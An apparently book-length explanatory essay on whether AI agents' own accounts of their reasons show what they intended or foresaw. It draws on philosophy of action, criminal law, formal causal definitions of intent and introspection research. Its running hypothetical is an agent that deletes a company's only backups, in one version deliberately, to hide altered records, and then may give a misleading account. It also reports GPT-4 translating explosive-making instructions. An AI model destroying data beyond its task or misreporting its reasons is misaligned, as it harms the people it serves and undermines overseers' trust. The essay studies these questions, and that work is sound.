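# Whether AI agents' self-reports of reasons reveal their intentions and foreseen consequences

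## What separates intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. When an agent's work goes wrong, the people in charge usually ask it why it acted as it did, and they treat its answer as evidence of what it meant to do and what it knew would happen. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished between the two. An *intended effect* is an outcome that the agent acted to bring about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A *foreseen side effect* is an outcome that the agent expected but did not act to bring about. An *unforeseen effect* is one that the agent did not expect when it acted.

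Suppose a company's server is nearly full, and an engineer tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent looks around, finds a large folder called "archive" and deletes it. The folder held the only backups of the customer database. At least three histories fit what happened:

- The agent wanted the backups gone. Earlier in the same job it had altered some customer records, say, and with the backups in place somebody could have restored the old ones.
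- The agent had read the list of files and knew that these were the only backups. It had no use for their loss, but this was the biggest folder on the disk, so it went ahead.
- The agent took the folder for old downloads, or assumed that copies existed somewhere else.

The command and the damage are the same in every case, but the engineer still has good reason to care which one happened. A clearer folder name might have stopped the agent that did not know the folder held backups. It would not have stopped the agent that knew and went ahead, and it would have helped the agent that was looking for the backups.

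Words like "wanted" and "knew" don't have to assume a conscious mind. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, assumes that intent can be defined without requiring a human brain. We can ask whether the prospect of losing the backups helped produce the command, and whether the agent had registered that loss as a likely result, without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

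### What there is to ask, and when

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that gives it a task description and a list of tools, such as a terminal. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next step. This loop repeats until the task ends.

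Many models also write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. In the disk case, it might include a remark that the archive folder is the largest and so the best place to start. Models also have *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes each piece of text. Anyone with access to the chain of thought can read it, but researchers need special methods to get information out of activations.

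A *self-report* is any statement an agent makes about its own reasons, knowledge, intentions or internal states. The engineer can ask for one before the deletion ("what are you going to remove, and why?"), during the job, or afterwards. If the engineer asks afterwards, the model's context may include the news that the backups are gone, and perhaps an angry message about it. An answer given before the deletion can't be influenced by the result, but asking beforehand may change what the agent does, since a question about what it plans to remove may prompt it to look more closely.

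### The question "Why?"

Much of the modern discussion of intention starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Not every answer to "Why?" fits that sense. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may explain that something startled him, which gives a cause of the movement but not a reason for it. An AI agent that deleted a folder because a faulty tool ran its command twice would be in a similar position.

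Duff argues in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, a study of intention in philosophy and criminal law, that a reason has to present the action as worth doing in some respect, even a trivial or wicked one. On Anscombe's account, a person who answers "For no particular reason" also accepts the question "Why?", because they did the thing on purpose but had no further purpose in view. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question.

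That refusal matters because one action has many descriptions, and a person may know about some of them and not others. In Anscombe's example, a man moving his arm up and down is thereby working a pump, filling a house's water supply, and poisoning the people inside. Similarly, the agent ran a command, deleted a folder, freed some disk space, destroyed the company's only backups, and ruined the database team's weekend. Whether it acted intentionally is not a definite question until we specify which description we mean, as Duff says we must always do.

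In the disk case, all three versions of the agent deleted the folder intentionally, so asking "Why did you delete the folder?" may not distinguish them. "To free up space" is a true answer for the agent that didn't know about the backups and for the one that knew but didn't want them gone. It may also be part of the truth for the agent that did want them gone. The engineer learns more by asking "Why did you destroy our only backups?", because the honest answers differ. The agent that wanted the backups gone can say "So that nobody could restore the old records", and the agent that didn't know about them can say "I did not know I was doing that." The agent that knew and went ahead, without wanting them gone, would find the question harder to answer.

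The question "Why?" can also be asked of each answer in turn. An agent might answer that it ran a command to delete a folder, deleted the folder to free space, and freed space because the engineer asked for it. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) points out that this order is the reverse of the one in which an agent reasons from an end to the means. A chain of thought that really did the planning would therefore start with the request and end with the command, the reverse of the answers given afterwards. The loss of the backups would be one of those answers only if the agent wanted them gone.

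### Why the foreseen side effect is the hard case

The agent that knew the backups would be lost and went ahead cannot dismiss the question "Why?" by saying it didn't know. It also cannot say what the loss was for, because the loss served no purpose.

Anscombe considered a man who knows that the water he is pumping will poison the inhabitants, but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that his answer falls outside the range of answers she had used to define intentional action. She then asked, "Can one determine one's intentions just by what one says they are?" A man who wanted the inhabitants dead could give the same answer.

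Other philosophers judge the same man differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes him as poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither intended nor desired the harm. Duff thinks each side is partly right. On his view, a person *intends* only what he acts in order to bring about, but he may bring about other things *intentionally*, and calling them intentional holds him responsible for them. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows that he will leave footprints, but it would normally be odd to say that he marked the snow intentionally. The remark makes sense if there was a reason to leave the snow untouched, even though his aims and knowledge are the same.

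If Duff is right, the adverb "intentionally" is a poor guide to what went on in the agent. Experimental work points the same way. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who starts a programme purely to make money and foresees another effect, but doesn't care about it at all. Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. An engineer who has just lost a customer database disapproves strongly, and so may be more likely to say the agent did it intentionally. It is therefore safer to drop the adverb and ask separately what the agent was aiming at and what it expected.

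The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew the line in roughly that place. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he calls a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person had it in view and thought it likely, but the prospect was not a link in that chain. Using "intentional" for both is confusing, but his criterion is useful. It makes the difference depend on what the prospect contributed to the act, not on how vividly the person pictured the consequence or how sure of it they were.

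Lawyers adopted Bentham's distinction, and they often treat the two forms as nearly equally blameworthy. Ashton gives the stock example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off. English judges tell juries that they may not infer intention in such a case unless they feel sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised it. Under the American Model Penal Code, a person acts "purposely" when the result is his conscious object, and "knowingly" when he is aware that the result is practically certain.

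The distinction matters more in moral philosophy. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Philosophers usually credit the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard modern example of two bombers who are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and foresees the deaths as a side effect. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber and may permit the tactical one.

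A harm is not excused just because it was foreseen rather than intended. The doctrine of double effect also requires a proportionately serious reason for accepting the harm, and plausible versions require the person to keep the harm as small as possible. An agent that knowingly wipes the only backups to free disk space has a weak reason, and it could have copied the files elsewhere first or asked. Its statement that it was only trying to free space might be true, but that would not excuse the deletion.

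### Duff's test of failure

Two agents can know the same things and run the same command, yet one may intend an effect that the other only foresees. Duff proposes to distinguish these cases by asking whether the action would have failed by the agent's own standards if the expected effect had not happened. If so, the agent intended the effect. Otherwise, it was a foreseen side effect.

Duff applies it to an English murder case. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set the house on fire to frighten her into leaving town. Mrs Hyam foresaw that someone might well die or get hurt. Her plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire or if Mrs Booth had not been frightened, but not if everyone had escaped unharmed. On Duff's reading, she therefore intended the fire and the fright but not the deaths.

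In the disk case, suppose a second copy of the backups turns up on another server. An agent that wanted the backups gone has failed, but one that only foresaw their loss while making room has still succeeded, because the disk has space on it. Asking the agent which it intended would produce another self-report. Because the agent is a machine, researchers can also restore the disk and run it again, this time with a second copy where the agent can find it, on a server with plenty of free space. If the agent tries to delete that copy too, it is not doing so to make room.

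One difficulty with the test concerns means. Suppose a swindler sends a begging letter containing a false story, and the recipient sees through the story but sends money anyway. The swindler has what he wanted, so the test seems to show that he never intended to deceive her, which is absurd. Duff replies that we must apply the test from the agent's point of view at the time of acting. When the swindler posted the letter, he believed he would get nothing unless the deception worked. Similarly, an agent that destroys backups to stop anyone restoring old records intends the destruction, even if it later turns out that nobody would have tried to restore them.

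Welcoming an effect is also not the same as intending it. Duff imagines a teacher who fails a student's essay because it is bad. He knows the grade will hurt her and is rather pleased about that, since she has annoyed him all term. Her hurt is still a side effect, as long as he would have given the same grade anyway. By that standard, if an agent says after the deletion that it is good to be rid of the old data, the remark does not show that the agent deleted the folder to get rid of that data.

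The hardest difficulty to resolve is what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The agent freed space by removing the backup files, so the loss of the backups may seem to have been its means. In Duff's example, a man beheads someone to try out a new guillotine and insists that he did not intend to kill her. Nobody will accept that, yet it is hard to state a general rule for when two effects are too close to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect, no clear resolution has emerged. The disk case is easier than the guillotine case. The agent's means was removing these files from this disk. Leaving the company with no backup anywhere is a further fact, because if the imagined second copy had existed, the same deletion would have left the company with a backup. Still, someone might object that the agent knew there was no second copy, so for this agent, removing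 the files amounted to leaving the company without a backup.

### What it aimed at and what it expected

So a self-report about the deletion can answer two different questions: what the agent was aiming at and what it expected to happen.

One inference from what an agent expected to what it intended is solid. Duff argues that nobody can intend a result without believing there is at least some chance of bringing it about, so an agent that had no idea the folder might contain the only backups cannot have been trying to destroy them. If its claim "I did not know" is true, the agent neither foresaw nor intended their loss.

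Beyond that, an agent can intend an outcome without expecting it, or expect one without intending it. A marksman who fires at a very distant target intends to hit it but expects to miss, so even proof of an aim does not show that the agent thought success likely. The tactical bomber expects the deaths with as much certainty as the terror bomber does, so proof of an expectation does not show an aim. A line in the agent's chain of thought noting that the folder holds the only backups would be strong evidence that it foresaw their loss, but would fit equally well with wanting the loss and with merely tolerating it. Surprise at the result, if it is evidence of anything, is evidence about what the agent expected.

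Anscombe distinguished expressions of intention from predictions by the kind of justification given for them. Suppose that before the deletion the agent writes that the backups will be gone after this step. If asked why, it might say that the command removes everything in the folder. That is evidence for a prediction, so it bears on what the agent expected. Or it might say that otherwise somebody could restore the old records. That is a reason for acting, so it bears on the agent's aim.

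People tend to infer what an agent expected from what it says it was trying to do. The agent says it was only trying to free up space, and the engineer concludes that it didn't know about the backups, though it never said that.

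## How can intention and foresight be defined for a machine?

Under Duff's test, an agent intends an expected effect if the action would have failed, by the agent's own standards, had that effect not happened. Computer scientists have expressed a similar idea mathematically. They specify how the agent scores each outcome and what it believes its actions cause, then calculate which outcomes its choice depended on.

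Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, corrected some faults in this definition and tried it on language models. Both papers treat side effects as unintended, however certain they are. Ashton works from the law, where treating all side effects as unintended is inadequate, so he adds a definition for those the agent considers nearly certain.

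### Causal models with a decision in them

A causal model is a list of variables, such as whether the disk has free space, with rules for how they influence each other. Some values come from outside the model, such as whether somebody made a second copy of the backups last month, and the rules determine the rest. Researchers can also make an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand and leaving the rules for the others unchanged. This lets them work out what would have happened if that variable had been different.

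Ward and colleagues use a version called a structural causal influence model, which adds decision variables, for which the agent supplies the rule, and utility variables, which are numbers for how good the result is by the agent's standards. In the disk case, the decision is whether to delete the archive folder. Arrows run from the decision to freed space and to the loss of the backups, and from each of those to the agent's utility.

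The arrows in the causal diagram rule out some intentions without any calculation. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. If the database team's ruined weekend doesn't affect the agent's score, directly or indirectly, the agent did not intend to ruin it.

### Would another action have been just as good?

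Under their first definition, an agent intended outcome *o* by action *a* if guaranteeing that another action *a′* would also bring about *o* makes *a′* just as good for the agent as *a*. Someone waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

Suppose the disk agent values freed space at +10 and losing the backups at −2. Deleting the folder does both, for a total of 8, while leaving it alone scores 0, so the agent deletes it.

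The agent intended to free space, because it would not delete the folder if the space would become free anyway. Leaving the folder alone would then score 10, compared with 8 for deleting it. The agent did not intend to lose the backups, because it would still delete the folder if they would be lost anyway. Leaving the folder alone would then score −2, still compared with 8 for deleting it.

If the loss of the backups is instead worth +10 and freed space is worth nothing, the agent issues the same command, but it now intends the loss of the backups and only foresees the freed space.

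| The agent's values | Outcome guaranteed if it leaves the folder | Score for deleting | Score for leaving | Did it intend that outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space +10, loss −2 | Freed space | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Space +10, loss −2 | Lost backups | 8 | −2 | No |
| Space 0, loss +10 | Freed space | 10 | 0 | No |
| Space 0, loss +10 | Lost backups | 10 | 10 | Yes |

The tie in the last row is enough because the formal version requires only that the expected utility of the agent's action be no greater than that of the alternative, with the outcome in question held at the value it would have had under the original action.

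### Means, mixed reasons and luck

The agent that wanted the backups gone so that nobody could restore the old customer records scores +10 if nobody can restore them, and nothing for the loss of the backups in itself. If the backups were certain to be lost anyway, leaving the folder alone would also score 10, so the agent intended the loss as a means. Ashton requires any definition of intention to satisfy *means-end consistency*, under which whoever intends a result also intends the steps needed to reach it. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

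Mixed reasons cause more trouble. Suppose freed space and lost backups are worth +5 each, so that deleting scores 10. If either one were guaranteed, leaving would score only 5 and the agent would still delete, which seems to show that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example in which a man plants a bomb that will kill two people whose deaths he wants equally. He would plant it even if one of them were going to die anyway.

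Both papers solve this by guaranteeing several outcomes together. If both freed space and lost backups are guaranteed, then leaving scores 10, so the agent intended both. The set of guaranteed outcomes must also be as small as possible. Without this condition, we could add the ruined weekend to the set and the score would still satisfy the definition.

Ward and colleagues also refine the definition to account for luck, by excluding circumstances in which the outcome would have come about anyway. Suppose a scheduled job empties the archive folder on some nights whatever the agent does. On those nights, the agent's deletion makes no difference to how much disk space is free by morning, so the agent intentionally causes the space to be free only on the other nights.

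They think the earlier paper goes wrong here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent trying to affect a variable intends the best of the outcomes it considers possible. For example, a video app might score points whenever a user keeps watching, and score most when the user falls asleep with the app on, though it can't influence whether the user falls asleep. By the earlier definition, the only watching the app intends is in the case where the user falls asleep. The revised definition gives the more sensible answer that the app intends the watching it brings about.

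### Why the agent's own beliefs enter

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent knows what deletion does. Philosophers have long discussed a man, named Louis in these papers, who sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. The pedestrian and the uncle are two people in Louis's causal model, although they are one person in a model of the real world. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention in terms of the agent's model, and they prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model.

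In the disk case, let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that deleting the folder will destroy the only backups. With the original values, deleting has an expected score of 10 − 2*p*. An agent that has read the file list might put *p* at 0.99, so deleting scores 8.02. For one that took the folder for old downloads, *p* might be 0.01, so deleting scores 9.98. Both agents delete the folder, and guaranteeing the loss would not make leaving it alone more attractive to either, so neither intended the loss, but only the first foresaw it.

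So the definition of intention does not separate foreseen from unforeseen effects; only *p* does. An agent can also intend an effect it thinks very unlikely, like the marksman who expects to miss. If the loss is worth +10, freed space is worth nothing, and *p* is only 0.01, deleting still scores 0.1 against 0, so the agent intends the loss. Ashton wants a definition to allow for this, since otherwise people could try for unlikely results with impunity.

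To say that the agent foresaw the loss, we need a threshold for *p*. Ashton's definition of oblique intent, the legal term for knowingly causing a side effect, requires the agent to think the effect almost certain. He points out that two probabilities are involved. Suppose the agent thinks its delete command has only an even chance of working, because it may lack permission. The chance that issuing the command destroys the backups is then about 0.5, but the chance that they are lost *if* the command succeeds in freeing the space is still 0.99. Ashton counts the second probability as enough for oblique intent, so the aircraft bomber who wanted the insurance money could not use his bomb's unreliability as a defense.

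Intermediate values of *p* correspond to recklessness, which the American Model Penal Code describes as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Small values can also matter when a machine repeats the same decision. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk of destroying something important with each of a hundred folders has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

An honest "I did not know" may not clear the agent of blame either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and they reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. They don't always use the agent's own probability. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, they use the probability he *would* have had if he had read them. By that standard, an agent that put *p* at 0.01, but would have put it at 0.99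 after a glance at the file list, is heavily to blame for a loss that it neither intended nor foresaw. If it avoided looking because it suspected what it would find, some courts would treat that as knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less helpful here because it doesn't distinguish intended effects from foreseen ones. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, could foresee its action causing the result, and aimed at the result. But Ashton accepts an "implicit aim" wherever some other available action was less likely to have the same result. Leaving the folder alone was less likely to destroy the backups, so under a literal reading of the definition, the agent that knew about the backups and merely tolerated their loss intended it directly. He defends the clause as a reflection of how courts reason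 when they can't see inside the defendant's head, and he may be right about courts.

### Choices the modeller has to make

Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on which variables are used to describe the situation, so two people who agree about everything the agent did can still reach different verdicts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, that person intends the death too.

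The same thing happens in the disk case if a modeller uses a single variable, "the backups are gone", to cover both the removal of these files from this disk and the company's having no backup anywhere. Guaranteeing that variable also frees the space, so leaving the folder alone scores 10 − 2 = 8, the same as deleting it, and the loss counts as intended. This is the problem of closeness again. The mathematics doesn't solve it, but it does show that the answer depends on whether the two events share a variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine one event without the other. An agent that has considered whether other copies exist can clearly tell the two apart.

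The modeller also chooses which alternatives to compare with the action. Besides leaving the folder alone, the agent could have copied the backups to another server and then deleted the folder. If the extra work lowers the score by 3, this option scores 10 − 3 = 7, just short of the 8 for deleting straight away. Guaranteeing the freed space would not change this comparison, because copying first frees the space anyway. Without the penalty for extra work, copying first would score 10, more than deleting straight away. Compared with copying first, then, the agent intended to avoid the extra work.

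An engineer probably wants to know why the agent deleted the folder without copying it first, and should ask that specifically. The answer "to free up space" explains only why the agent didn't leave the folder in place.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when run again with that outcome fixed in its environment, subject to the same conditions about smallest sets. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent makes the best available choice under every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only when the change scores strictly higher.

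Their clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Earlier researchers had trained an agent to play it and then moved the coin. When they put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, would have looked the same as the first in ordinary levels, but it stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

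Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It didn't hint if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still did if the user had mentioned an apple. These were single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

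In one trial that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4's behaviour changed when the outcome was already guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, like Louis with the pedestrian, in which case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or GPT-4 may have already made the connection, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, the intention may have been real.

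The same thing could easily happen with the disk. Suppose the engineer reruns the job and tells the agent that the backups in the archive folder are already lost to the company. If the agent had thought the folder held old downloads, it now learns about the backups and may stop and ask before deleting anything. By the definition, that change in behaviour would mean it had intended to destroy the backups, even though it hadn't known they were there. A message that fixes an outcome also gives the agent information, and the experimenter has to separate the two effects.

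A larger study, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't rely on single conversations. The researchers had GPT-4 write 669 multiple-choice questions about being helpful or harmless. In one, a user is struggling to save money, and one possible reply suggests making a budget. The researchers recorded each model's choice, added a sentence saying the user had already made a budget, and asked again. They counted a model as intending to help if it first chose a helpful reply and then switched to a different helpful reply or a neutral one.

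The smallest models scored lowest. GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score. All of these models are now old.

The same study tested for unethical means with 915 scenarios. In one of them, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one is their boss's. A model could suggest that the user talk openly about their ambitions or that they spread rumours about the boss. The researchers counted an intention to use unethical means if the model suggested talking openly when it knew nothing about the boss's job, but spreading rumours when it knew about the job. No model made this switch consistently.

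The scores are easier to trust than the claim that they measure intention. A high score may show only that the model kept track of the conversation, for example by no longer recommending a budget to someone who already has one. The second test also mixes reasoning ability with tolerance for unethical choices, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-3.5 chose the unethical option more often than GPT-4, and they suspect that GPT-4 reasoned better but was less tolerant of such choices. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, so its own results are partly circular.

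### Does the agent have values and beliefs to estimate?

All of these definitions need the agent's values and beliefs, or behaviour regular enough to stand in for them. One act reveals very little about either. Let *c* be the value the agent places on keeping the backups, and *p* the probability it assigns to losing them if it deletes the folder. It deletes the folder whenever the expected loss, *p* × *c*, is less than the 10 it gains from the space. If *c* is 2, it deletes the folder even when it is certain of losing the backups, but if *c* is 2,000, it does so only when *p* is below 0.005.

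An engineer who sees the deletion therefore learns only that *p* × *c* was less than 10. An agent that says "I did not know" is claiming that *p* was small, while one that says "I did not think it mattered" is claiming that *c* was small. The deletion fits both claims, so the engineer needs separate evidence about *p* or *c* to check either one. For instance, the engineer could see what the agent does with a folder clearly labeled as holding the only backups. If the agent refuses to touch that folder, then *c* is large, and its claim of ignorance about the archive folder becomes more believable.

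Ashton expected foresight to be easier to establish in machines than in people, because investigators can inspect an algorithm and read off what it predicted. But he also noted that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Similarly, a language model has no labelled place where it stores the probability that the backups will be lost, so researchers have to estimate *p* from its answers, actions or activations.

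An agent may not have a single degree of belief to estimate. Ward and colleagues checked whether models accept what follows from their own answers. They asked, for example, whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. When GPT-4 answered yes to the first two kinds of question, it answered yes to the third 84.7% of the time. The best model in the study did so 88.6% of the time. An agent might similarly agree that a folder holds the only backups and that its command will delete everything in the folder, but deny that the command will delete the only backups. The definitions don't settle whether that agent foresaw the loss, because they assume one consistent set of beliefs.

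Values raise the same worry, because language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt, as Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. If rewording the task can make an agent leave the folder alone, then a change in behaviour after the engineer fixes some outcome proves little about the agent's intentions. The engineer would have to run both versions of the job many times and also try some irrelevant changes.

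### The dispute over the word "intends"

Some researchers think nobody should use these words for language models. Ward and colleagues report that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against describing such systems with terms like "believes", "knows" and "intends", which carry assumptions about minds. People who hear one of these terms may assume the system has the rest of a human psychology too. For example, an engineer who reads that an agent "intended" to destroy the backups may imagine that it felt resentment or had been hiding a plan for weeks.

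Ward and colleagues reply that a behavioural definition avoids the problem. "The agent intended to free space" then means that it would have left the folder alone if the space had been free anyway. Even a sceptic about machine minds can test this claim, because it is about what the agent would do. They connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we may describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals whenever that helps explain and predict what it does.

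The reply works, but it relies on a rather thin notion of intention. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to anything that adapts. A thermostat, for example, would seem to intend a warm room because it turns the heating off once the room is warm. They answer that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. How appropriate it is then becomes a matter of degree, and their answer doesn't settle the degree for a given language model.

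The reply also covers aims better than foresight. Whether an agent changes course when an outcome is fixed may show what it was after, but fixing a side effect can leave its behaviour unchanged whether the agent expected the effect or never considered it. For beliefs, Ward and colleagues use a different behavioural measure, close to one suggested by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked. This measure is reasonable for many purposes, but it is circular for judging an agent's account of itself, because an agent that consistently answers "I did not know the backups were there" would count as not having known.

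## Where does an agent's answer to "Why did you do that?" come from?

An agent that keeps saying it didn't know about the backups may be reporting what it knew, or it may be giving the answer that best fits the situation, as anyone reading the logs could. To judge how far we can trust the answer, we need to know how the system produces it.

Suppose the agent deleted the folder an hour ago, and the engineer now asks, "Why did you delete the archive folder?" The harness, the program wrapped around the model, adds this question to the end of the transcript of the job so far and sends it all to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists building prompts and managing state among the harness's jobs, so the harness controls what the model reads before it answers.

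The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the transcript and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model wrote the delete command the same way. The model has no record of why the agent acted to look up, except any reasoning the agent wrote down at the time.

The engineer gets back a *stated reason*, meaning the reason an agent gives for an action, whether or not it caused the action. At least four things can shape it:

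- The visible transcript. It shows a request for disk space and a list in which "archive" is the largest folder, so the model can infer that size was the reason.
- General knowledge of why people and AI systems act. The text that models learn from is full of stories about deleted files, and in many of them somebody forgot to check.
- Training towards acceptable answers. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer an apology for an oversight to "I saw the backups and deleted them anyway".
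- Activations from the time of acting. The network computed these while it was writing the command, and some of the information in them may still affect the answer.

Activations can have this effect because most language models store some intermediate results as they process each piece of text and use them when processing later pieces. When the model answers the engineer, it therefore has both the text of the command and some of what it computed while writing it. If the harness has discarded the stored results, the same model can recompute them from the same text.

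Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that information can travel this way. While a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, they added the vector for a concept, such as death, to its activations. They then removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without an injection, so it gave no clue. At first the model almost always said no. When the researchers also gave it a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. But the researchers had planted the concept themselves, and it is much simpler to report than a reason for deleting a folder.

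### Who else could give the same answer?

A colleague who reads the transcript can make the same inferences from it, and also knows in general why files get deleted. The colleague hasn't had the model's training in giving acceptable answers, but that training contains no information about this particular deletion. Only the activations could give the agent *privileged access*, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer of the same text lacks.

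The harness can also take information away from the agent. Suppose that just before the deletion, the agent wrote that the folder seemed to hold the only backups. If that line is still in the transcript when the engineer asks, both the agent and the engineer can read it. But a harness may drop earlier reasoning to save space. The model then has to answer from the remaining text, and if it reprocesses that text, its new activations won't reflect the missing line either. It may say that it took the folder for old downloads, which would contradict its earlier reasoning even though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

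Or suppose the engineer switches to a different model before asking. The new model receives a transcript in which the commands appear as its own, so it will probably answer, "I deleted the folder because…" Its activations reflect how it reads the transcript, not how the old model came to write the command. Its explanation could still be fluent, confident and correct, and the engineer couldn't tell from the wording that the explanation came from a different model.

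A *confabulation* is an explanation that sounds sincere but is produced without access to the real cause. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn against treating text as a report on a process just because a system has learned to produce the two together. They point out that psychologists found a similar gap between people's explanations and the processes behind them.

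### How people explain their own choices

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

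In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, although nearly all could remember them. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide."

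Even people who name the right cause may have guessed it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. After persistent questioning, a little under a third said that seeing the cord swing had helped.

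Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before giving them the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't, which weakens the apparent evidence that people had some access to the cause.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't there. An agent could answer the engineer in the same way, by thinking of a reason agents delete folders and checking the transcript for anything that rules it out.

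To test this idea, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave participants a woman's long application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts about her, including whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The researchers calculated correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

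| Quality rated | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For three of the qualities, the participants agreed with the observers but had little idea what had influenced their own judgments. They were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were at least as accurate, and their answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Most people already know that good grades make someone seem intelligent, so the participants didn't need to observe their own minds to get that right.

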